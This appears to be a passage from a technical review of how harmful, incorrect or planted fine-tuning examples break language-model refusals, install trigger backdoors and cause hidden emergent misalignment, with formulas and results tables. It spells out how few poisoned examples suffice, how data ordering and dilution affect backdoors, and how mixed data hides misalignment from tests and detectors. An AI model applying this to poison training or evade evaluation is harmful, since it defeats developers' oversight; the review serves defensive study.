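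L(q) = −ε log q − a log(1 − q)

to the average loss. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so −ε/q + a/(1 − q) = 0, and therefore

q = ε / (ε + a).

The model gives harmful answers exactly as often as its training data did. Log loss always has this effect because it is a strictly proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines such a rule as one whose expected score is best only when the forecast matches the true probabilities. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the model forecasts the next token, not whether the resulting statement is true. Log loss also has no term for the harm a reply would do.

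If 1% of the data answers dangerous requests and 5% refuses them, the harm rate on such requests is 1/6, or about 17%. Setting q equal to τ gives the breakdown point:

ε*(τ) = a · τ / (1 − τ).

| Share of refusals (a) | Harm rate at ε = 1% | Breakdown point for τ = 10% | Breakdown point for τ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.11% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 17% | 0.56% | 0.26% |
| 10% | 9% | 1.11% | 0.53% |

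For τ = 10% and a = 5%, the breakdown point is 0.56%. In a dataset of 5,000 examples with 250 refusals, the model could tolerate 27 harmful replies but not 28. With no refusals in the data, a single harmful reply would be the only example of how to respond to a dangerous request, and the model would answer all such requests.

In this calculation, the harm rate depends only on the ratio of harmful replies to refusals. Adding 5,000 arithmetic problems to the dataset above halves both ε and a, so the harm rate stays the same. The breakdown point falls to 0.28%, but reaching it still takes 28 harmful replies. Even for a perfectly fitted model, a tolerated share can't be interpreted without knowing what the clean data contain.

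Image classifiers have shown the same behaviour. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained a network to sort 50,000 small pictures into animals and objects. They first relabelled 30% of the cats as objects, which corrupted only 3% of all the labels, and then trained the network until it reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones. On new pictures, it called about 30% of cats objects and left other animals largely unaffected.

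Harm confined to one kind of request would be easy to miss in an overall harm rate. If a model answered every request in one of SORRY-Bench's 44 equally sized categories and refused all the others, its overall harm rate would be 2.3%.

In another experiment, Nakkiran and Bansal relabelled pictures of one class as another with a probability p that they varied from 0 to 1. The error on new pictures rose roughly in line with p. An ideal classifier would always choose the majority label, so it would make no such errors until p reached one half, and would then make them every time. The median fails in a similarly abrupt way, and a language model could in principle do the same if it always gave its most probable reply. In the calculation above, such a model would refuse until harmful replies outnumbered refusals, so the breakdown point for a = 5% would be 5% instead of 0.56%.

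However, the image networks also gave only their top choice, and they still reproduced the 30% error. Nakkiran and Bansal suspect that a network that has fitted every wrong label repeats those labels on similar new pictures. Results for language models are mixed. Fraser and colleagues found that their fine-tuned Llama models were less harmful on average at a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely token, than at 0.7. They found no clear difference for Mistral.

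### Why real models depart from the formula

*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) reports harm rates for an aligned 4-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on GSM8K mixed with harmful examples. The harm rate was 43%, 45%, 52% and 55% at harmful shares of 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%. GSM8K's mathematics problems contain no refusals, so the formula with a = 0 predicts 100% at every share. Assuming some hidden refusals does not fix the prediction, because they would have to equal 6.5% of the dataset at the lowest share and 42% at the highest. The comparison is rough, since the study counted a prompt as harmful when its highest estimated harm probability exceeded 0.4, and at least a tenth of prompts met that criterion before fine-tuning. Even so, the harm rate rises far too little across the four shares to fit any fixed value of a.

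One cause is that fine-tuning usually stops long before the model fits its data exactly. When Nakkiran and Bansal stopped training early, their network did not reproduce the 30% error even on its training images.

The same calculation shows what early stopping does to the breakdown point. Write z for the log-odds of a harmful answer, log(q/(1 − q)). If z is the only thing training can change, one step with learning rate η raises it by

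η · [ ε − (ε + a)q ].

An aligned model starts with q close to zero, so each early step adds about ηε, whatever the share of refusals. One pass through n examples in batches of B takes n/B steps and adds about ηεn/B, or ηk/B, where k is the number of corrupted examples. The total therefore depends on k, not on the corrupted share ε. A second pass roughly doubles the total.

Raising q from 0.1% to 10% means raising z by 4.7. If each harmful example adds 0.1 to z, that takes about 47 examples, which is 4.7% of a dataset of 1,000 but 0.047% of a dataset of 100,000. In this simplified model, the breakdown point after a short run is therefore above zero even with no refusals in the data, and it falls as the dataset or the number of passes grows. A real model has billions of parameters, and one harmful example can affect many kinds of reply, so the calculation explains why the number of harmful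 examples might matter but doesn't predict how many it would take to break a real model.

Earlier safety training also changes the breakdown point. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyses a model as if it had learned from all its datasets together, each weighted by its size. On this view, old safety examples act as extra refusals. If their remaining effect equalled that of 250 refusals in a fine-tuning set of 5,000, a dataset with no refusals of its own would behave as if a were 5%. Its breakdown point for τ = 10% would then be 0.56% instead of zero.

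But the same analysis implies that this protection is fragile. Ji and colleagues prove that when a model is trained on a small new dataset, its fit to each old dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. The original training text is much larger than the safety data. If it is a thousand times larger, the fit to the safety data worsens on the order of a thousand times faster than the fit to the original text. Ji and colleagues call the resulting pull towards the original text elasticity. It could make the model refuse less often even when the new data are clean.

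The theorem assumes that the model trains on all the datasets at once, whereas ordinary fine-tuning uses only the new one, so the theorem cannot be used to calculate how many refusals the old safety training is worth. The starting model's behaviour does not reveal that number either. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reproduces measurements in which GPT-4's stated probabilities closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and matched it less closely afterwards. Reinforcement learning can make a model refuse almost every time without any dataset in which refusals are that common, and two models with the same refusal rate may need very different numbers of harmful examples to lose it.

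## Openly harmful examples: does the number or the share decide?

Researchers have varied both the number of openly harmful examples (dangerous requests answered in full) and the amount of clean data mixed with them. Their results can help show whether a model's tolerance depends on the number of harmful examples or on their share of the data.

### Small doses

Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported that ten harmful examples were enough to break the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, 2023). Ten examples are also enough for more recent open models. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), Asif and Mohammadi Amiri used ordinary LoRA to fine-tune several of these models on only ten harmful examples, then measured harm rates on three public sets of harmful prompts that did not overlap with the training examples.

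| Model | AdvBench | DirectHarm4 | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 72.3% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 69.0% | 67.5% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 70.5% | 69.0% | 75.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 74.0% | 72.0% | 79.0% |

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* reports training six open models on 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful examples and no clean ones, with three runs per model at each dataset size. Each run made three passes through the data in batches of four, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, so five examples gave at most six updates. The original models refused at least 91% of the AdvBench requests. The table shows how many of the three runs left each model refusing 20% or fewer.

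| Model | 5 examples | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Yi 1.5, 9 billion | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Every model had stopped refusing by 25 examples. Across runs with 25, 50 or 100 examples on three of the models, the average refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 95.5% to 1.0%. After 100 examples, the classifier Llama Guard labeled between 84% and 98% of the replies unsafe, depending on the model and the run.

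The exact threshold is uncertain. Ten examples broke the larger OLMo model in all three runs in the table, but neither five nor ten broke it in a separately trained set of runs. Each run used different harmful examples, a different random starting adapter and a different batch order.

In all of these runs the corrupted share was 100%, which no customer would reach by accident. To imitate a realistic customer, the researchers also trained the Llama model on sets of 100 examples that mixed harmful examples with clean ones from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and replies. With 5 harmful examples, the harm rate was 78% to 94%. With 15 it was 82% to 98%, and with 35 it was 98% to 100%. The original model's rate was 4% to 5%. The fine-tuned models learned the ordinary task in every case. The breakdown point for this set-up is therefore at most 5% for any harm limit τ between 5% and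 78%.

Five harmful examples on their own cut the Llama model's refusals to between 0% and 5%. With 95 clean examples added, they cut refusals to between 0% and 10%, so lowering the corrupted share from 100% to 5% made almost no difference. The comparison is imperfect because the model received 75 updates with the larger set instead of six. The clean examples may also have contributed, since *When Safety Routing Breaks* found that ordinary instruction data can weaken refusals without any harmful examples. Still, adding 19 clean examples for every harmful one did not protect the model.

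### Growing the dataset at a fixed share

If the share decided, a dataset could grow without becoming more dangerous, as long as the percentage of harmful examples stayed the same. In *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025) ran experiments that test this. They aligned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model themselves, using 5,000 refusals and 5,000 ordinary replies. They then fine-tuned it on GSM8K mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples, and measured the harm rate on 1,000 new prompts. They mainly studied safeguards, but they also ran ordinary fine-tuning without any.

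| Dataset size | Corrupted share | Harmful examples | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 0 | 2.2% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 16.2% |
| 1,500 | 10% | 150 | 38.7% |
| 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 55.7% |
| 2,500 | 10% | 250 | 63.2% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 300 | 57.3% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 71.3% |

With the harmful share held at 10%, the harm rate almost quadrupled as the dataset grew from 1,000 to 2,500 examples. The harm rate was also nearly the same with 200 harmful examples among 2,000 (55.7%) as with 300 among 1,000 (57.3%), although the harmful share was 10% in the first dataset and 30% in the second.

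The previous section's simplified model of a short training run predicts this pattern. In that model, each harmful example raises the log-odds of a harmful answer by a fixed amount, whatever the share. With 100 harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers rises from 2.2% to 16.2%, an increase of 2.15 in log-odds, or 0.022 per example. The increase per example is 0.022 with 150 harmful examples, 0.020 with 200 and 0.017 with 250. The model also predicts the decline at the end, because the gradient shrinks once most answers are harmful.

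If the same rate holds below 100 examples, about 74 harmful examples would raise this model's harm rate to 10%. That is 7.4% of a dataset of 1,000 but 3.0% of a dataset of 2,500. A customer who measured the tolerable share on a small sample and applied it to the full dataset would overestimate how much harmful data the model can tolerate.

The rise at 10% could come from the number of harmful examples or from longer training, because both grow with the dataset if the number of passes stays the same. Training was equally long for the three mixtures of 1,000 examples, yet the harm rate climbed from 16.2% to 71.3% as harmful examples replaced clean ones, so longer training cannot be the whole explanation. It does seem to contribute, since 250 harmful examples among 2,500 did more damage than 300 among 1,000.

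One possible reason is the optimiser. Adam, which most fine-tuning uses, rescales each step so that its size depends little on the gradient's size. A batch with three harmful examples may therefore move the model much less than three times as far as a batch with one, so the same number of harmful examples would do more damage when spread over many updates. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports a similar pattern for backdoors. When the researchers put more planted examples in each batch, it took more of them in total to install the backdoor. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on planted data.

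The type of clean data also changed the harm rate, even when the number and share of harmful examples stayed the same. When Ham and colleagues repeated the run with 100 harmful examples among 1,000, they got a harm rate of 19.5% instead of 16.2%. With the mathematics problems replaced, the rate was 41.7% for film-review sentences, 26.8% for news articles and 23.7% for general instructions.

Earlier safety training mattered mostly when there were fewer harmful examples. With 100 harmful examples, the harm rate was 48.1% for a model aligned on 1,000 safety-training examples, 22.8% for one aligned on 5,000 and 16.2% for one aligned on 10,000. With 500 harmful examples, the three rates were 79.8%, 71.1% and 71.3%.

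In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, five harmful examples broke a Llama model, but Ham and colleagues needed far more to seriously damage a different one. Their model had learned to refuse using prompts from the same collection as the test, which may have made it look more robust. The training recipes and judges also differed. In both studies, the percentage of harmful examples was a poor guide to the damage, but the results don't give a common number to use instead.

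### Backdoors need a nearly constant number of examples

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports the most direct test of count against share, which concerns backdoors. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model was fine-tuned on three kinds of example: ordinary instructions with helpful replies, harmful questions with refusals, and planted examples, which paired harmful questions containing a trigger with harmful answers. The number of refusals always equalled the number of planted examples. Each run made one pass through the data in batches of 32 at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, with five runs for each combination of planted and clean examples.

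Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how often the trigger worked. The researchers summarised the results with a fitted formula for the success rate, where n is the size of the dataset and k the number of planted examples:

success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^k).

According to this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 planted examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000, so the necessary share falls from 3% to 0.034%. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so this one is safer to use within the range they tested than beyond it.

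The backdoor was also hard to notice. After training with 100 planted examples among 1,000, one model gave harmful answers to 96% of harmful questions that contained the trigger and refused every harmful question without it.

The researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The amount of clean data again made little difference, although this model needed more planted examples than Llama did. They also taught it a harmless backdoor, answering in German when the trigger appeared. The success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 planted examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

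The number of planted examples a backdoor needs is nearly constant across dataset sizes, but it depends on the learning rate. For the German backdoor in a dataset of 1,000, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

The order of the data also matters. Backdoors formed most reliably when the planted examples were spread at random through the dataset, which is how training software normally arranges data. When the researchers put all the planted examples first, the Llama model learned the backdoor, but training on 100,000 clean examples afterward brought the success rate close to zero. When the planted examples all came last, 100 were enough but 20 were not, and the model needed fewer if it had seen less clean data beforehand. Planted examples at the end had little effect when the learning rate declined to zero.

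Clean data thus weakens a backdoor when the model trains on it after the planted examples, but hardly at all when the two are mixed. In a shuffled dataset, the planted examples keep appearing until training ends. A company would get more protection from the same clean examples by fine-tuning in two stages, with its least trusted data first, than by shuffling everything together.

The paper's best-known result comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to continue ordinary text. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the data, meant to make a model write gibberish in response to a trigger. They tested for this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict.

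The backdoor failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The figure of 250 does not apply to fine-tuning, which starts from an already trained model and uses a different training procedure. The researchers' fine-tuning experiments needed fewer planted examples.

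In other experiments, too, the count mattered more than the share, but the thresholds differed widely. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 planted examples in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000. In *SilentCall* (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues found across 161 fine-tuning runs that the number of planted examples determined whether a backdoor formed. None formed with fewer than 750, and the backdoor usually spread to ordinary requests once planted examples outnumbered clean ones.

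A tiny share of poisoned data does not always work, either. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), planted documents made up 0.01% or 0.0005% of the pretraining data, and after later training the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts. The researchers ran each condition only once. A more complicated behaviour may need more examples than producing gibberish does, and a backdoor can fade during the safety training that follows pretraining.

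### Model size

In 2024 Bowen and colleagues concluded that larger models are more susceptible to poisoned fine-tuning data. Newer experiments show no consistent trend. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri found that after ten harmful examples, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model had slightly higher harm rates than the 9-billion-parameter one. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* reports the opposite pattern in two OLMo models, where ten examples broke the larger model in three runs and the smaller in none. But ten examples did not break the larger model in the second set of runs, which removes most of that difference.

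The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor seems to depend little on model size. The threshold in *The 'Sure' Trap* was about the same for Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the 250 pretraining documents worked on models whose sizes differed by a factor of more than 20. Larger models could still be more exposed in practice, because companies train them on more data, and more text from outside sources gives an attacker more places to plant the same number of documents.

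The models in these newer experiments have at most 14 billion parameters, except for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose size OpenAI has not published. The results therefore don't establish what happens in much larger models.

### When clean data can cancel the damage

Clean data can counteract a harmful example only if it shows the model a different response to the same kind of prompt. A mathematics problem does not show how to answer a request for a bomb recipe, but a refusal does. Refusals contradict general compliance much more directly than they contradict a backdoor, because a model can fit both the refusals and the backdoor examples by complying only when the trigger is present.

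A small regression model makes the difference concrete. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, use ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights, to explain how clean data can interact with a trigger. One can apply the same idea to refusals. Score a refusal 0 and a harmful answer 1. The predicted score is u for any dangerous request, plus v if the request contains the trigger. With k planted examples that contain the trigger and r refusals that do not, training minimises

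k(1 − u − v)² + r·u² + λ(u² + v²),

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Ordinary clean examples contain neither a dangerous request nor the trigger, so they do not appear in the formula. The minimum is at

v = 1 / (1 + λ/k + λ/(r + λ)) and u = λv / (r + λ).

If the harmful examples contain no trigger, the v term disappears and the solution is

u = k / (k + r + λ).

The table gives the scores for k = 100 and λ = 20.

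| Refusals in the data (r) | Backdoor: request with trigger | Backdoor: request without trigger | Harmful examples without a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 0.83 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

Adding 10,000 refusals almost eliminates general compliance but barely weakens the backdoor. It also makes the backdoor harder to find, because the model now refuses dangerous requests that lack the trigger. This fits Pallakonda and colleagues' finding that a backdoor usually spread to ordinary requests when there were too few clean examples.

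In the limit of many refusals, the backdoor's score is k/(k + λ), which depends only on the count. For general compliance, the score depends on how many refusals counteract the harmful examples, as in the previous section's formula for a perfectly fitted model. The corrupted share of the whole dataset doesn't decide the outcome in either case. That share is a useful measure only if refusals make up a fixed proportion of the clean data, so that adding clean data also adds refusals.

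Ham and colleagues provide evidence that refusals work this way for general compliance. They trained one model on 1,000 safety-training examples and then on 1,000 customer examples. They trained another, which started without safety training, on the two sets mixed together. With 100 harmful examples among the customer's data, the harm rate was 48.1% when the safety examples came first and 2.0% when they were mixed in. With 500 harmful examples, the rates were 79.8% and 15.7%.

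The mixed runs had lower harm rates than the formula for a perfectly fitted model predicts. Even if all 1,000 safety examples had been refusals, the formula would predict 9% and 33%. A likely reason is that training stopped before the model had fitted the harmful examples exactly. Mixing also spread the refusals throughout training, so it did not end on harmful examples alone.

In the experiments where dilution failed, most of the clean data contained few or no refusals. This was true of the GSM8K problems that Ham and colleagues used, and probably of the Alpaca examples mixed with the five harmful ones in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. It may also help explain why harm rose so little with the corrupted share in *Beyond Average Safety*, since clean problems that barely counteract the harmful examples give little protection even in large numbers. Customers' data are probably similar,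 because support tickets and invoices rarely include refusals of dangerous requests.

Clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. Clarke and colleagues showed this first with a harmless trait, answering in German. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 examples associated with that trait, all containing the name Michael, and the model never answered test questions in German. After they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind without the name, it answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

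Longer training did not cause this effect. When the researchers trained on the planted examples alone for as many steps as the largest mixture, the model still gave no German answers. They suggest that the model links the trait mainly to the task when the task and the name always occur together, and that adding clean examples of the same task makes it link the trait to the name instead. In the regression above, the trigger's own weight v also rises, from 0.45 with no refusals to 0.83 with 10,000.

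They found a smaller effect for misaligned behaviour. They fine-tuned the same model on 970 examples, some or all of which showed an assistant gaming the test used to grade it, under an instruction that asked only for a passing result. When all the examples were of this kind, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that instruction, about the same as before training. When only 20% were of this kind and the rest were normal answers under a normal instruction, the rate was 15.7%. The rate did not rise under the normal instruction.

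These results show that harm can fall as the corrupted share rises, which contradicts an assumption behind a single breakdown point. In a dataset of 30,000 examples, the German backdoor worked 58.7% of the time when 30% of the examples were planted and not at all when 100% were. The worst case over all possible corruptions still cannot become less harmful as the share grows. But a tester who tries one kind of planted example only at a high share, believing this to be the harshest test, could declare a dangerous dataset safe.

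The effect still requires a minimum number of planted examples. In another experiment by Clarke and colleagues, training on outdated bird names made a Gemma model reply like a 19th-century speaker when a prompt contained the trigger. With 600 planted examples and 20,000 clean ones, 77.3% of its replies were in this style. With 100 planted examples in a dataset of the same total size, 7.7% were. No amount of contrast helps much if the model has seen too few examples of the trait. This is consistent with the regression, in which k/(k + λ) is small when k is well below λ.

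Clean data can undo a backdoor if it directly opposes the planted behaviour and comes later in training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports this for GPT-3.5 Turbo models that had learned to answer in German from 90 or 180 planted examples among 10,000. Further training on about 100 German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, although thousands of ordinary examples mixed in with the planted ones had not prevented it from forming. So few examples were enough because the researchers knew which behaviour to oppose, and a company that does not know what an attacker planted cannot target it this way.

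The share of harmful examples can matter again when the provider caps the number of updates. If a provider makes a fixed number of passes over the data, the number of times the model trains on a harmful example grows with the corrupted count, as in most of the fine-tuning experiments above. If the provider instead stops after T updates with batches of B examples, the model trains on about εBT harmful ones, whatever the size of the dataset. With 1,000 updates in batches of 32 and a corrupted share of 1%, that is about 320, whether the customer uploaded 100,000 examples or a million. Under such a cap, a customer could collect more data with the same corrupted share without exposing the model to more harmful examples, but the model would also learn from only a fraction of the new data.

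## Incorrect and subtly bad examples, and misalignment that spreads

A fine-tuning dataset can make a model harmful even if it contains no requests for anything dangerous. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from one narrow topic to others, in models fine-tuned only on insecure code. A company's data would more likely mix some wrong answers with many right ones, and several research teams have since varied the share of wrong answers.

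### Wrong answers among right ones

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples about finance, health, law or programming, with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the answers incorrect. Every field except programming had one series of runs with obvious errors and another with subtle ones. Each run made one pass through the data in batches of four. A model trained mostly on obvious errors advised a future parent to put all their money into high-risk stocks. One trained mostly on subtle errors confidently explained US patent law using a rule that no longer applies.

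The researchers tested each model on up to 100 questions from its own field and on general prompts from earlier work on emergent misalignment. An automated judge graded the replies from 1 (harmless) to 5 (evil), and grades of 4 and 5 counted as misaligned.

The paper contradicts itself about the results. The abstract says that 10% to 25% incorrect data dramatically degrades performance in the field but not moral alignment. The results section calls the effect on both insignificant, and a caption there says moral misalignment is noticeable only above 75%. The discussion reports that dangerous and misaligned outputs rose by an order of magnitude at 10% to 25%, and the conclusion describes a dramatic drop in performance and safety at 10%.

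The appendix supports the results section. This table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to the general prompts.

| Incorrect share | Finance, obvious errors | Finance, subtle errors | Law, obvious errors | Law, subtle errors | Programming, obvious errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 25% or 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 9.5% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 22.5% | 38.9% | 29.7% | 46.5% | 0% |

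Misaligned answers first appeared when 75% of the fine-tuning data was corrupted, but bad code never produced any. Subtle errors did more damage than obvious ones at 90% but less at 75%. The table omits health because the appendix repeats the finance results in place of the health results.

The models that gave no bad answers in testing may not have been completely safe. The percentages suggest only about 40 scored answers per model, since 2.3% is one in 43 or 44. If so, a model that misbehaves 7% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of giving no bad answers. The researchers also tested at temperature zero, which hides bad answers that are possible but not the most likely. They trained three models per condition but did not report how much their results varied.

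Answers to questions from the model's own field followed a similar pattern. The next table shows how many of about 100 answers were dangerous and how many were excellent after training on obvious errors.

| Incorrect share | Finance: dangerous | Finance: excellent | Health: dangerous | Health: excellent | Law: dangerous | Law: excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 0 | 89 | 0 | 92 | 0 | 78 |
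| 10% | 0 | 16 | 0 | 42 | 0 | 9 |
| 25% | 0 | 14 | 0 | 44 | 1 | 5 |
| 50% | 10 | 17 | 7 | 32 | 6 | 6 |
| 75% | 51 | 6 | 51 | 14 | 37 | 5 |
| 90% | 72 | 2 | 71 | 8 | 87 | 0 |

When up to 25% of the training data was incorrect, at most 1% of answers were dangerous. In programming, 3% of answers were poor or dangerous when 10% of the training data was incorrect, compared with 4% for the original GPT-4o.

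The claims of a dramatic drop at 10% incorrect data may refer to the loss of excellent answers. In finance, these fell from 89 to 16, but the incorrect data probably didn't cause the fall, because the number was about the same at 10%, 25% and 50%. Fine-tuning itself could have caused it, for example if the training answers were plainer than GPT-4o's usual ones. We can't tell from this experiment, because the researchers never fine-tuned a model on entirely correct data, and their graphs show the original GPT-4o at 100% correct instead.

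The results therefore do not support a limit of 10% for broad misalignment. They also show why the definition of a breakdown point needs its accuracy condition. When 75% of the fine-tuning examples had obvious errors, about half of the finance model's answers to finance questions were dangerous, so any customer who tested it would reject it. When 75% had subtle errors, the judge rated 94% of the model's finance answers good or excellent, but 5.0% of its answers to general prompts were misaligned, so a customer who checked only finance questions might deploy it.

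### Lower thresholds in other tests

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found a lower threshold for health advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They also trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong. With insecure code, it appeared only when 75% of the examples were insecure, and it was still mild. Their test had 44 prompts, and their judge counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. They warn that 25% is not a lower bound, since earlier poisoning attacks had worked with much smaller shares of bad data.

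Earlier safety training made little difference to how misaligned the model became. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became misaligned to a similar degree. But Ham and colleagues found that more safety training beforehand considerably protected a model's refusals against 100 harmful examples.

Wang and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity into separate features. One feature, which they call the toxic persona, is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, although the misalignment score was still zero.

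Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, including malicious ones. A malicious character is more likely to give bad advice, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens that character and its other behaviour. The early rise at 5% suggests this process starts well before tests detect any harm.

A provider might use such signals as a warning, but diluted data could weaken some of them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a related method that compares a model's activations on unrelated text before and after fine-tuning. The difference revealed the topic of the training data, but mixing ordinary pretraining text into that data mostly removed this signal.

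Even smaller shares of bad data may make a model dishonest. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) mixed bad medical advice into ordinary instruction data, then tested whether models under pressure would contradict facts they stated correctly when asked neutrally. Adding 1% bad advice lowered the honesty score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by 25% and that of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 8%, compared with the original models.

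A second test by the same team, which looks for conflicts between a model's reasoning and its final answer, gave less consistent results.

| Share of bad advice | Llama deception rate | Qwen deception rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25.7% | 18.9% |
| 5% | 21.1% | 25.0% |
| 10% | 26.0% | 26.1% |
| 20% | 23.5% | 26.3% |
| 30% | 30.6% | not reported |
| 50% | 26.7% | not reported |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the Llama model needs about 30% bad advice before it becomes clearly more deceptive. But judging by the percentages, the test appears to have used about 180 scenarios, so each rate has a standard error of roughly three percentage points. Chance alone could produce a rise of 4.9 points at 30% and a fall of 3.9 points at 50%. The Qwen model's rates rise more steadily.

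The same team simulated a company that trains its assistant on conversations with users and their feedback. The assistant became markedly less honest when only 10% of the simulated users were biased.

These thresholds also depend on which bad examples a dataset contains and how long training lasts. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that some harmful examples cause much more misalignment than others, so two datasets with 10% bad advice can have different effects. In most runs in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), misalignment increased as the loss on the training data fell. A longer run could therefore exceed a harm limit that a shorter run on the same data stays under.

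### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

Mixing bad data with good can hide misalignment without removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in *Conditional misalignment*. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the models on 6,000 recipes. The fish and seafood recipes, which made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data, all included something dangerous, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod. The other recipes were safe. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions, each in an ordinary version and in one that mentioned fish or the sea.

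After fine-tuning on data with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions and matched the original model on a standard test of truthfulness. However, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% were misaligned when the user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry.

An appendix shows that GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions when poisonous recipes made up only 10% of its fine-tuning data, and more as that share rose. The main text reports no such answers at any share.

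The second experiment mixed insecure code with helpful replies to everyday chat requests. Dubiński and colleagues asked the eight questions as usual, then repeated them with a standing instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. The table shows the rates of misaligned answers.

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, ordinary test | GPT-4o, coding instruction | GPT-4.1, ordinary test | GPT-4.1, coding instruction |
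|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

With a harm limit of 10%, the ordinary test would suggest a breakdown point above 90% for this kind of corruption. Testing with the coding instruction shows that it is at most 20%. Some misalignment appeared under that instruction even when insecure code made up 5% of the data. DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved similarly with both insecure code and bad security advice. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain things to a complete beginner.

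Betley and colleagues had found that GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on ordinary questions, and 65% of the time when the prompts resembled coding tasks. Replacing a tenth of the data with chat therefore removed nearly all the misalignment detectable with ordinary questions, but much less of the misalignment in coding contexts.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit bad examples by becoming worse in general or by becoming worse only in similar contexts. Training on the chat data makes the general change less likely, because the data show good answers to everyday questions, but it does little to prevent bad behaviour in coding contexts. Similarly, training on refusals to prompts that lack the trigger leaves a backdoor in place.

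The type of clean data may also explain why Wang and colleagues did see misalignment on ordinary questions with 75% insecure code. They mixed it with secure code, so the prompts gave the model no way to separate good answers from bad ones. The comparison is rough because the teams used different questions and judges, but clean data seem to protect mainly against harm on the kinds of prompt they contain.

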